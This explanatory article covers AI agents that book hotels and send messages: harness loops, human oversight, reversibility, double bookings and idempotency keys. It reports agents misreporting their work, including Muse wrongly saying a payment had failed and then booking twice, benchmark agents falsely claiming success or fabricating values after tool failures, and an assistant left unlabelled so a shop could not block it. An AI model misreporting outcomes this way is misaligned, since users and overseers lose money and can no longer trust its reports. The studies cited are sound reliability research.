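# AI agents that book travel and send messages: how deploying them differs from deploying a chatbot, and how reliable they are

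## What is an AI agent that acts for its user, and how does it make a booking?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs become actions such as a search, a payment or a sent message. By autumn 2026, several companies offered agents that could book a hotel room or a flight, answer email and arrange meetings on behalf of one person. These products grew out of chat models, the language models behind most chatbots, which produce answers for a person to read before anything happens.

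A chatbot can help a person word a reply to a coworker's email, whereas an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or charge a card. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory it needs to take such actions and sets its permissions and limits.

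At the start of a task the harness gives the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one takes. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that software executes. A call that searches for hotels might look like this:

`search_hotels(city="Lisbon", check_in="2027-03-12", check_out="2027-03-14", guests=2)`

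The harness checks the call against the agent's permissions, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then produces its next output from that longer text. This loop repeats until the model writes to the user instead of making another call, or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. Two products that use the same model can differ a great deal because one harness may include a payment tool and the other may not.

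The kind of action a product can take distinguishes an agent from a chatbot better than tool use does, because many chatbots also search the web. Read actions only retrieve information, for example by checking a price, opening an email or listing free rooms. Write actions change something outside the conversation, for example by making a payment, cancelling a booking or sending a message.

OpenAI made much the same distinction when it released an early agent called Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a document about the product's safety testing, singles out "actions that affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It also separates a task, meaning the user's goal, from the actions that achieve it. If the task is to buy a pair of shoes, the actions are searching for shoes, going to the shop's checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI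 counted the last of these as risky. A single request therefore usually involves many read actions and a few write actions.

### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a quiet hotel in central Lisbon for two people, from 12 to 14 March, for less than €150 a night.

1. Request. The agent turns the sentence into the values that a search needs: a city, two dates, a number of guests and a maximum price. "Quiet" and "central" may have no matching field, and the user has not specified whether the €150 includes tax. The agent has to ask or guess. Nothing outside the conversation has changed.

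2. Search. The agent sends these values to a hotel database, or types them into a website, and gets back a list of rooms with prices. This is a read action, and the agent can repeat it with other dates or districts without committing the user to anything.

3. Choice. The agent compares price, location, reviews and cancellation terms, then either settles on a room or shows the user a shortlist. This step may involve no tool call at all, so it is neither a read nor a write action. It nevertheless fixes what the user is about to pay for.

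4. Traveller details. The agent supplies the guests' names, an email address and a telephone number. Typing them into a form may change nothing yet. Submitting the form is a write action, because another company now has the user's personal data and may start holding the room.

5. Payment. The agent supplies a card and completes the purchase. This is the write action with the largest consequences: the user now has a reservation with cancellation terms attached, and the hotel has one room fewer to sell. Many products pause here for a confirmation, in which the agent shows the proposed write action and waits for the user's approval.

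6. Confirmation number. The hotel's system, or that of the company selling the room, returns a booking reference. The agent reads it from the system's response, from the web page or from an email in the user's inbox. This is a read action, and it provides the agent's best evidence that the reservation exists on the hotel's side.

7. Report. The agent tells the user the hotel, dates, price and reference. The report stays inside the conversation, so it is not a write action. If the user also wanted the agent to tell a travelling companion, the email to the companion is one, and it goes out in the user's name.

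In the basic case, only the fourth and fifth steps change anything outside the conversation. But if the agent guesses the dates in the request wrong, it uses those dates to search and choose, and at the fifth step the user pays for a booking on the wrong dates.

### Programming interfaces and screenshots

An agent can reach a hotel's booking system in two ways. One is through a programming interface (API), a set of requests that a company's system accepts directly from other software. The `search_hotels` call above is one such request. The agent sends each piece of information in its own labelled field, and the price, cancellation terms and booking reference come back as labelled data too. An agent can use an API only if somebody has built the connection and the supplier allows its use.

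The agent can instead book through the website that human customers use. The harness takes a screenshot of a browser and passes it to the model, which responds with an instruction to click at a certain point or type certain characters. The harness carries out the instruction and takes a new screenshot, and this repeats until the booking is complete. OpenAI's Operator worked this way. OpenAI trained its model in two stages. Supervised learning, which is training on worked examples, taught it to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then improved its reasoning, its correction of errors and its handling of unexpected events.

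Working through the screen lets an agent use far more of the web, because the supplier does not have to build anything. It also takes more steps, and each step depends on the model reading an image correctly. In tests before Operator's January 2025 release, OpenAI found that it almost always read long random-looking strings (access keys and Bitcoin wallet addresses) off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made mistakes when it did. A hotel's booking reference is a shorter string of a similar sort, and a programming interface would deliver it as text.

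A product can use both methods. Vayo, an AI travel agent from Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings, either orders through a direct connection to the supplier's system or browses the supplier's website as a person would, according to a news report from Taiwan, 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). If a supplier doesn't accept bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to make the final payment, so the user performs the fifth step. A later report from the same outlet, *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026), adds that Vayo currently books mainly through direct connections.

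### Logins, cards and the inbox

How much of the user's own access the agent needs depends partly on whether it books through a programming interface or a website. With a programming interface, the company behind the agent can hold the account with the supplier, and the user may only have to provide traveller details and a way to pay. On a website, the agent needs whatever a person would need to make the booking, which can include a card number, a login if the user wants a member's rate, and sometimes a code that the site sends by email or text message.

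An agent can log in and pay without seeing the user's password or real card number. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's announcement of its personal agent, describes one way to do this. Login details are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them. For payments, a digital wallet called Link generates a card number that works only once, so the user's real card details stay hidden. Meta also plans to support 1Password, a password manager, so that Muse can use logins the user already has.

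Vayo also uses its access to the traveller's inbox to build an itinerary from hotel and flight confirmations and to watch for lower prices on rooms already booked. 商傳媒, citing the company's privacy policy, reports that this access is read-only. Each account can connect one inbox. Glenn Fogel, chief executive of Booking Holdings, said in early November 2026 that most participants in the closed test were willing to let Vayo read their entire email history.

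Muse users choose whether the agent may only read their email (a read action) or also send it (a write action). An agent with read-only access can still misread a message or reveal its contents elsewhere, but it cannot use that access to reply to anyone.

General-purpose agents can access much more than a booking requires. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among what both Muse and OpenAI's competing product can access.

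### From Operator to always-on agents

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for a limited group of users. It worked in a web browser under the user's supervision and was meant for everyday errands such as ordering groceries, booking reservations and buying event tickets. OpenAI launched its next such product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025 (*OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You*, 2025). *From Chat to Action*, the abstract of a talk by Panero, an engineer who works on ChatGPT agent, describes it as a shift towards pursuing goals autonomously over many steps.

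Isa Fulford, a member of the team behind ChatGPT agent, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the user started every task, and that in future the agent should also act without being asked. When Ars Technica tried the agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser in 2025, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), OpenAI says it solved this problem with ChatGPT Work, which came out in July 2026 and can work on a project for hours.

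Always-on agents, which keep working on standing goals while the user is away, reached a wider public in September 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta offers it for single tasks, such as sending an email or booking travel, and for longer efforts, such as selling a car, lowering a bill or setting up a business. Muse continues working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. Meta says most of what people need is free, with subscriptions for heavier use.

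OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements, help with budgeting and write software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A user can talk to the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. The initial release was gradual and limited to the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans in certain countries.

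Travel companies were building narrower agents over the same months. *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026) reported in August that Google had begun a limited test in the United States of an agent that books hotels. Lola, an AI travel agent, appeared at the end of September. Steve Hafner and Paul English, co-founders of the travel search site Kayak, launched it with backing from Booking Holdings, according to *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI* (Motta, 2026). Some headlines, including *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026), make the link to Booking.com sound more direct than it is.

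Lola, Booking.com's AI assistant, shows live prices and availability and completes the booking within the conversation. It covers hotels, restaurant tables, activities, events and whole trips (24matins, *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages*, 2026). Basic access is free, and the paid plans cost $5 and $25 a month.

Booking Holdings is also behind Vayo, a separate product. The company invested $100 million in it and opened an invitation-only test in the United States on 14 October, with general release due in the first half of 2027. Vayo began mainly as a trip planner, but on 17 November Vayo (2026) announced that it could book every part of a trip.

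As of August 2026, shortly before most of these launches, AI tools accounted for less than 1% of the nights booked across the accommodation market, according to 商傳媒, which does not give a source for the figure. The figure covers AI tools in general, so the share that agents booked on their own could be no higher. Shares of some travel companies fell when Muse arrived, 24matins reports, because some investors feared that people would use agents to bypass specialist booking sites.

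## Why does acting for a user need different safeguards from answering questions?

A chat model's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, and that person may notice it first, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect before anybody has read it. A developer who gives a chat model the tools to act therefore has to decide what will check for mistakes in place of the reader.

### The missing human check

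The argument has four premises:

1. Language models make mistakes, and testing before release does not remove all of them.
2. A person reads a chat model's answer, and decides whether to act on it, before it has any effect.
3. Readers notice some of the mistakes, so fewer mistakes cause harm than the model makes.
4. An agent's harness runs every tool call that its permissions allow, and no person sees the call first unless the developer has built in a confirmation.

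If the same model moves from answering questions to acting and nothing else changes, more of its mistakes cause harm, because the user no longer checks its output before it takes effect. To keep the harm at its old level, the developer has to restore that check, reduce the number of mistakes or make each mistake less harmful.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by five researchers, distinguishes augmentation from automation. In augmentation, a person reviews the output before it takes effect and serves as a "reliability backstop", whereas in automation the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when no one reviews its work. In the blog post *New Paper*,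 three of the five researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, write that tools can be less reliable if someone reviews their output, which they call a reliability "discount".

How much human review helps depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, and experiments suggest that they miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks shown on screen. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a check failed visibly, they readily saw that something was wrong. A booking for the wrong weekend is more like the planted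 defect, because the hotel's system accepts it without an error message.

Web agents produced similar results in a smaller study. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a technology firm to judge answers that an agent had found online. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. In an earlier round, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

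Neither experiment measured how often people catch a wrong date or price on a booking page, which should be easier to spot than a flaw in program code. Checking also takes the time the agent was supposed to save. One participant interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task themselves than check every step an agent takes.

### What the check is worth

A simple formula shows how these quantities combine:

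**expected loss = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught before they take effect × average cost of an uncaught error**

Nuclear engineers split risk in a similar way, into the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences.

In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 bookings and gets 2% of them wrong. That is 200 errors, and each one that isn't caught costs $400. An additional row in the table uses the catch rate from the programming experiment.

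| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Readers catch 90% of errors | 200 × 10% × $400 | $8,000 |
| Readers catch 28 of every 71 errors | 200 × 43/71 × $400 | about $48,500 |
| Nobody checks | 200 × 100% × $400 | $80,000 |
| Nobody checks, but half the errors can be undone for $50 each | (100 × $400) + (100 × $50) | $45,000 |

If a reader catches 90% of errors, removing that reader multiplies the loss by ten. To make up for that through accuracy alone, a system with a 2% error rate would have to reach 0.2%, or one wrong booking in 500. Rabanser and colleagues think agents need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time for high-stakes work without supervision.

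Having a reader who performs no better than the programmers did would leave about the same loss as having no reader but a cheap way to undo half the errors. Using both would reduce the loss to about $27,000.

The formula leaves out the time or money spent on checking, but it shows how much checking is worth. In this example, a reader who catches 90% of errors saves $72,000 over 10,000 bookings, or $7.20 per booking. Most people would spend a minute confirming a booking to save that much. If a mistake cost only $20, as it might for a restaurant table, the same reader would save 36 cents per booking, and the interruption might not be worthwhile.

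### Effects that are hard to undo

The $50 repair in the example is available only for some actions. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- Read actions, which leave nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions, which have an exact opposite. The agent can delete a file it has created.
- Compensable actions, which have no exact opposite but allow an acceptable repair, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
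- Irreversible actions, such as a payment that has settled, for which no repair exists or the cost is prohibitive.

If the user changes their mind after a compensable action, somebody has to bear a loss. If the action was irreversible, such as sending an email, nobody can fully meet the new request. Both results follow from the definitions, so they hold however good the model is. Developers can instead change the set of tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

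*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter standard for true restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A hotel booking usually fails this test because the hotel has received the guest's details and its terms determine whether cancelling is free. Cancelling therefore compensates for the booking rather than restoring the earlier state. Even a refund can leave the user with a large cost, for example if every other room in town has doubled in price.

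Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. But Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipients may already have read it. Which view fits depends on the content, since a second email can correct a wrong meeting time but cannot undo the disclosure of someone's diagnosis.

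Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, made a later edit on someone else's behalf, and then restored the version saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. An agent that undid its changes to a shared calendar in the same way could delete an appointment a colleague had added since.

Irreversible actions appear to make up a small share of agents' tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations. The share of irreversible calls is also a poor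 measure of the risk per task, because one wrong payment can cause all the loss in a task that also includes thirty searches.

When OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards in January 2025, the model made 13 troublesome errors in 100 everyday tasks. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. They included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food delivery and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

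### Other people, and the user's own accounts

Unlike a chat answer, which goes to the person who asked for it, a booking or message also reaches people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a hotel's staff or a colleague. A mistake can waste their time or money. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, accounts for this by saying that a model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users and non-users alike.

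Some of these third parties object to dealing with agents at all. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

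Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction the following March. The district court held that Amazon was likely to succeed because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). A federal appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 and sent the case back to the lower court. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help (EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). This was the first federal appeals court to consider how US law on unauthorised access to computers applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

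The dispute matters for safeguards as well as competition. If a shop cannot tell whether an agent or the customer is placing an order, it has no reason to ask whether a person has seen it, so the agent's developer or the user has to provide any check.

An agent that can use someone's travel account to make a booking may also be able to cancel other trips, spend loyalty points or see a passport number, whereas a chat model asked about hotels receives only the question.

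OpenAI says an agent should act within an agreed scope that covers what it may do, how much money and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March through a saved travel account. The model should first repeat the plan back, with a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish, and ask whether to go ahead. OpenAI's document describes intended behaviour, and the company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

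### Unfinished tasks and repeated errors

An agent that stops after paying for a flight but before finding a hotel leaves the user with a ticket and nowhere to stay, while a chat model that stops halfway leaves the user with half an answer. A lost connection can also make it unclear whether a step succeeded, and an agent that tries again may book the same room twice.

Database engineers use the saga pattern to handle tasks that fail partway through. They pair each step with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes a research system that applies this pattern by having a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task. If a trip booking fails, that might mean cancelling the hotel and then the flight. Each cancellation can still carry a fee, and the airline can refuse to cancel.

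*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions or their effects. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory, and even fewer works deal with a payment that has already gone through. OpenAI asks its models to prepare for a crash before they take an irreversible step, for instance by saving a backup, trying a dry run or recording what they have done and how to reverse it.

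Thousands of people may also use the same agent, so an update that makes it confuse 3 April with 4 March affects all of them at once. The formula gives the same expected loss whether 200 wrong bookings have 200 separate causes over a year or one cause in a single morning, but the single morning is much worse for the hotels and support staff. On the other hand, a fault that always appears in the same kind of task is easier to find and fix. The Princeton University researchers consider unpredictable failures the greater obstacle to reliable use. They also warn about agents that use one another's output, because one agent's error can become the basis for the next agent's work.

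Chat models also repeat errors, but each reader gets a separate chance to notice them if they have some way to tell that the answer is wrong.

### When a chat answer causes the loss

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to another page on the site, which the chatbot's answer linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week and never received the reduction.

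In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had denied liability for the information its chatbot gave. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

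This case is a difficulty for the argument because a person did stand between the output and its effect: Moffatt read the answer and decided what to do. But Moffatt did not know the fare rules and had no reason to doubt the airline's own site, and so did not catch the error. A human check works only if the person can recognise the mistake. No one at the airline reviewed the answer before it reached the customer, either. The Princeton University researchers therefore count customer service chatbots as automation, along with unattended agents.

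A difference remains, though a smaller one than the four premises suggest. The chatbot could not spend Moffatt's money. Moffatt still had to buy the tickets, and telephoned an Air Canada employee that day to ask how large the discount would be. A question about the deadline might have exposed the error. An agent with a saved card could have read the same wrong sentence and bought the tickets seconds later. (The tribunal decided who pays for a company's chatbot, which leaves open who pays when a customer's own agent makes the mistake.)

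### When a booking is safer than advice

Some answers can do more harm than some write actions, such as booking a hotel room. Many rooms can be cancelled for free, but some advice cannot be undone once a person has followed it. OpenAI lists a wrong medication dose among the mistakes a model can make, and a patient who takes that dose may suffer far more than a traveller who has to cancel a room.

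But free cancellation helps only if somebody notices the error before the deadline. A traveller who discovers the wrong dates at the reception desk can no longer use the $50 remedy and pays the full $400. The user still has to check the booking, but can do so on Tuesday evening instead of at the moment of payment. This extra time is useful, but it depends on the agent accurately reporting what it has booked.

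### Where different actions fall

Answering and acting therefore differ in degree. The difference depends on whether someone who could recognise a mistake sees the output in time, how reversible its effects are, and who else they reach. The table compares some common outputs on these three dimensions.

| Output | Does a person see it before it takes effect? | Can somebody reverse it? | Who else does a mistake affect? |
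|---|---|---|---|
| List of hotel prices | Yes | Nothing to reverse | Nobody |
| Advice on a fare rule or a medicine | Yes, but the reader may be unable to spot an error | Depends on what the reader does | Usually nobody |
| Draft email | Yes | Yes, by deleting it | Nobody until the user sends it |
| Hotel room with free cancellation | Only if the agent pauses | Mostly, until the deadline | The hotel |
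| Non-refundable flight | Only if the agent pauses | Little or not at all | Fellow travellers |
| Message with the wrong meeting time | Only if the agent pauses | Mostly, with a quick correction | The recipient |
| Message that reveals private information | Only if the agent pauses | No | The recipient and anyone the information concerns |

The agent's access and the number of people who use it can also make any of these outputs riskier. Even a search can do harm if the agent puts the user's social security number in the request.

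Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default rule for each level of reversibility. An agent may read freely, and it may make a fully restorable change if it tells the user afterwards. For a compensable action, it should ask first or stay within a budget the user has approved. It should always ask before an action that is hard to recover from, and never take an irreversible one without explicit authorisation.

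Under these rules, an agent could book the refundable Lisbon room on its own if the user had approved €150 a night, but it would have to ask before buying a non-refundable flight or emailing the user's medical details. Assigning actions to levels takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed the pair's draft ratings of software tools with help from an AI system, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were stricter. The rules also cover only tool calls, so they don't stop a chat model from telling someone the wrong dose.

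## How does a booking go wrong?

An agent can get a booking wrong even when it is trying to do what the user asked. It may pay twice, choose the wrong airport or report a reservation that does not exist. These execution errors are different from overstepping, where the agent does something the user never authorised.

### Two rooms instead of one

In September 2026, a reporter for a technology news site asked Meta's agent Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. The result was The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. A French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), gives the sequence of events. The reporter supplied card details through a process involving the bank Chase and the payment company Stripe. Muse then reported that the transaction had failed and that the card had not been charged, although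 the payment had gone through. Shown a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a Marriott confirmation number. But it had made two separate reservations for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one to spare the reporter another $408 plus taxes and fees. (AI agents wrote this summary and no person read it before publication, so its finer details deserve some caution.)

Muse is supposed to ask for approval before it confirms a purchase, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*. An approval request would not necessarily have helped, because the reporter wanted a room, and anyone who has just read that a payment failed has good reason to approve another attempt.

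Le Fil IA does not explain why there were two reservations. The agent may have tried again after an unclear payment result, or it may have submitted the same form twice.

### When the agent cannot tell whether it has paid

Suppose an agent submits a payment and gets no reply before its time limit runs out. There are three possibilities:

- The request never arrived. There is no booking, and the agent can safely try again.
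- The hotel's system made the booking, but the reply got lost. Trying again buys a second room.
- The hotel's system is still processing the request. A check would find no booking yet, but trying again still buys a second room.

The agent gets the same time-out in all three situations. If it tries again, the user may pay twice, and if it stops, the user may be left without a place to stay.

An agent that gets no reply to a booking request can check whether the booking exists before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works with nine recent models that were told to perform every action exactly once. The 25,930 runs used six simulated services, including billing and email, that failed in twelve ways, and a hidden record showed what each service had done. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because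 they checked first, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the request was still in progress, even the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve this last problem. Suppose one request has been lost and another will go through in an hour. Until then, every check gives the same result for both, so the agent cannot tell them apart. An agent that always completes the booking within half an hour must resend the lost request. It therefore also resends the slow one, and the user ends up with two rooms.

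Waiting prevents duplicates if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, but few services publish one. In Li's tests with widely varying delays, even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than a simple remedy that software engineers already use.

### A key that makes repeats harmless

The remedy is a unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key. The software attaches the key to its request and uses the same one whenever it repeats that request:

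1. The agent sends a booking with the key `7f3a`. The hotel's system books the room and stores the key with the result, but the reply gets lost.
2. The agent sends the same booking again, still with the key `7f3a`.
3. The hotel's system recognises the key and returns the original booking reference without booking or charging again.

If the first request never arrived, the second makes the booking. If the first is still in progress, the system carries out only one of them. The agent can therefore keep trying until it gets an answer.

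When every write action in Li's simulation accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every run that still had a duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried.

The second of these mistakes is easy to make. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that software calculates from the agent's identity, the action's type and details, and the approximate time. If the agent spells a guest's name differently and the software recalculates the key, the hotel's system will treat the request as a new booking.

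Models can also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second key after a time-out. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right all 40 times.

It is therefore safer for the harness to store the key and attach it automatically. When the harness did this and keys were available for every write action, 99% of Li's runs completed the task without a duplicate. A harness that simply repeated failed requests on its own reduced the share of such runs from 72% to 50%.

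### Why a website is harder

An agent that clicks through a hotel's website usually has no way to attach a key, because the page's buttons and form fields don't let it mark a second payment as a repeat of the first. Some websites create a key automatically, but this may not help if the agent reloads the page and starts again. The hotel also can't reject every booking that resembles an earlier one, because some families want two rooms.

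Muse was probably in this position at the Marriott. When it launched, it could book some flights, but not yet hotels, through a programming interface from the British company Duffel, according to the travel news site PhocusWire. Muse can also use a browser to book on a supplier's own site.

Agents also often fail to finish bookings in a browser. When the consultancy Bain tested agents on airline websites, some spent 10 to 20 minutes stuck on a date picker or fare selector before giving up. Websites also ended the session while an agent was still working. An interruption during the search only wastes time, but one at the payment step leaves it unclear whether the booking went through.

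In that case, the agent should look for evidence elsewhere, such as a confirmation email, the list of bookings in the user's hotel account or a card transaction. If it finds nothing, it should tell the user that the outcome is unknown, which would also have been the accurate report at the Marriott.

Some reliability tests don't check whether an agent that retries after a time-out books twice. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) deliberately made tools fail while agents booked flights and did office and shopping tasks. One type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. But the test simulates a time-out by returning an error without running the tool, so retrying can't buy a second ticket.

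### Wrong details, lost conditions and changed prices

Other errors happen without a technical fault. In *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), Andrew Jordan, technology chief at the travel software company Travelport, says that even a vague request has to end in a precise booking. An agent asked for New York, he says, "can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close".

**Wrong date, name or airport.** An agent might take "next Friday" to mean this Friday, book a passenger under a nickname, or choose London Stansted for someone who has a meeting near Heathrow. The booking system accepts these errors because they are valid entries, and they are easy to overlook. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked the answer key of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. In one task, the key listed tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, although the instructions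 called for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson.

An agent can fail to apply a condition the user set earlier. For example, a user asks for a room with free cancellation, and forty steps later the agent sorts the remaining hotels by price and books a non-refundable rate. The condition is still in the model's input, but the text of every page the agent has opened since now follows it. Cuadron and colleagues report that errors become more frequent as this input grows.

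**A misapplied fare rule.** An agent might buy the cheapest ticket for someone whose plans may change, wrongly assuming the airline allows changes. In τ-bench, the airline compensates passengers for a delay only if they change or cancel their trip. The answer key had an error in applying this rule, with $150 awarded to a passenger who didn't want to change or cancel.

**The price can change after the search.** An agent finds a room for €140, but by the time it reaches the payment page the price is €165. With an always-on agent, hours can pass between search and payment because the user may be slow to respond to a proposal. The agent has to compare the final total, including taxes, with the amount the user approved, and ask again if the total is higher.

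### False reports

Many users will rely on the agent's report to find out whether a booking went wrong. Muse wrongly reported a failure, which can lead a user to pay again. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite error, false success, which *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) defines as an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded. A traveller given such a report may arrive at a hotel without a reservation.

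*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,797 simulated airline conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one example, an agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Agents failed in 393 conversations and claimed success in 45% of those, or about a tenth of all conversations. They admitted the failure in 38%, and the rest were unclear. In telephone and internet support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures.

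Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the others in the study. The 45% may also be too high, because Advani counted a conversation as failed when the final records did not match the benchmark's answer key. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues found that the faults had carried over to τ²-bench. Some agents may therefore have truthfully reported a correct action that did not match a faulty key.

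Some bookings go wrong because the software does not make a failure clear to the agent, as when a payment page goes blank. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly marked it. Adding one sentence to the instructions to name a failure state cut the dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

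Agents also overlook their own duplicate actions. In Li's study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had repeated an action. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a failure is easier to repair when the agent reports it, because somebody then knows there is something to fix.

### Which errors a user can see in time

A confirmation before payment helps only if the screen contains the information that would expose the error.

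| Error | Can the user see it before paying? | What may reveal it later |
|---|---|---|
| Double booking | Usually not, because each request looks like a single purchase | A second email or card charge |
| Wrong date, name or airport | Yes, if the screen shows the details in full | The confirmation email, or staff at check-in |
| Lost condition | Only if the screen shows the relevant terms | The booking terms, or an attempt to cancel |
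| Misapplied fare rule | Rarely, unless the user knows the rule | An attempt to change the ticket |
| Changed price | Yes, if the total is current | The card statement |
| False report | No, because it comes afterwards | The hotel's or airline's own records |

The user or the agent should check the supplier's records soon after payment, to catch a double booking or a false report before the cancellation deadline.

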